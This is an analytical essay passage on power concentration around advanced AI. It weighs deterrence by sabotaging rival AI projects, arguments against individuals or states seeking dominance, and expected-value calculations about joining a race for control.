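Sabotage could start with cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's models and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that something like this may happen by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and had the means to stop it.

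Both conditions may be hard to meet. If a state has five hidden data centres and its rival has a 90% chance of finding and disabling each, the rival has only a 59% chance of disabling all five. Sabotage also encourages people to hide their work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons programme in secret.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race because deterrence would slow both sides down. But it warns that AI projects may become so well protected that cyberattacks and other covert sabotage no longer work. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The analogy with nuclear weapons is also imperfect, because a state that retaliates after a nuclear attack can see that the attack has happened. Under MAIM, it has to strike first, on its own judgement of what a rival's computers are about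 to produce. It may start a war over an ordinary commercial project if it strikes too early, or lose everything if it waits too long.

Deterrence by sabotage would keep the world multipolar, but with a permanent risk of attack. Bostrom suggests that "enlightened resistance" might make a singleton less likely if creating one would do more harm than good. He also warns that resistance can be harmful and risky, which applies to sabotage. Bombing the data centres of a power that is almost certain to win could start a nuclear war without changing who wins. It would also be a mistake if the singleton would have been good.

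### Seeking power for good values

Individuals face a version of the same question. If only a narrow range of values leads to a near-best future, someone who believes they have the right values might conclude that they should get as much power as possible. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use an example to argue against this conclusion.

In the first hypothetical case, people's values would never converge, however long they reflected. Someone holds a billionth of all power, and by their values, the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if they held all power. If they spend their life seeking power and multiply their share by a hundred, that fraction rises to a millionth.

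In the second case, many humans, and perhaps AIs and aliens too, would come to share the right values under good conditions. Humanity in this case has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future achieves 10% of attainable value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 then adds a millionth of attainable value, as much as a lifetime of seeking power did in the first case. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a dedicated person can do more good than that. They conclude that people should mostly act as if values might converge, because more is at stake if they do.

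The calculation gives ordinary people a reason for restraint, but it has an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, and that includes the people most likely to seek dominance. If the head of a government or an AI company had a 1% chance of gaining control of everything, the attempt would be worth 1% of attainable value by their own standards, which is ten thousand times the millionth in the example.

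Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds reasons against seeking dominance that apply even to people who want it for the sake of peace. People with a lot of power may not behave as nobly as they expected to, and may be wrong about who is responsible enough to have it. People are also more likely to succeed at things that others want to happen. And someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be would want everyone to increase the total resources instead of fighting over them. If ten equally strong people each spent a fifth of their resources trying to rule the others, each would still have a one in ten chance of winning, but a fifth of the total would be gone.

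The essay describes these as "not knock-down arguments" and gives a counterargument. Suppose the future is good only if people make five separate decisions correctly. If five people make one decision each, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 8%. If one person makes all five decisions, with a 50% chance of getting them all right and a 50% chance of getting them all wrong, the chance of a good future is 50%, even though that person is less reliable on each decision.

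This is one of the better arguments for a single controller, but it works only if a ruler who judges one issue well also judges the others well. A person who is right about war may still be wrong about digital minds. If the single ruler's five decisions were independent too, the chance of getting them all right would be 3%.

### If someone will dominate anyway

People who seek dominance often reply that there will be one ruler anyway, so the choice is who it will be. Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that argues superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country had better build it first. The idea that power will end up in one place has some support. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, because human societies have grown from bands into states and international organisations, and because a breakthrough in AI could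 give one group a decisive lead. But he also noted that some technologies, such as cryptography, might make central control harder, and many of the singletons he had in mind would not be single controllers.

Suppose a divided world would achieve 10% of attainable value, a bad ruler 1%, and a less bad ruler 4%. If the less bad candidate joins the contest for dominance, there is a 90% chance that one of the two wins, and each is equally likely to. The expected value is then 3.25% (0.45 × 4 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). If the less bad candidate stays out and the bad one has a 60% chance of dominating anyway, the expected value is 4.6% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10). Joining is better only if that chance is above 75%. If a contest between the two also has a 20% chance of destroying everything, the threshold rises to 82%.

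The reply is therefore correct when dominance by someone worse is nearly certain and nobody can prevent it. That is most plausible late in a race, when one of two powers is about to win. Early on, believing that such dominance is coming can help make it happen, because each side joins the race for fear that the other will. Inspections that let each side see that the other was holding back would remove that reason for joining.

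The candidates also have to judge which of them is less bad, and each is likely to choose itself. Russell thought the Americans would make better masters than the Soviets, and many people who want their own side to win the AI race make a similar comparison. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports on American officials who cast their country as the superhero. Outsiders can better judge a candidate by what it is willing to give up before it wins. It could admit foreign inspectors, build AI that refuses to help any one leader seize control, or give other countries an irrevocable share of the resources. These commitments would make its victory less bad for everyone else and give its rivals less reason to attack.
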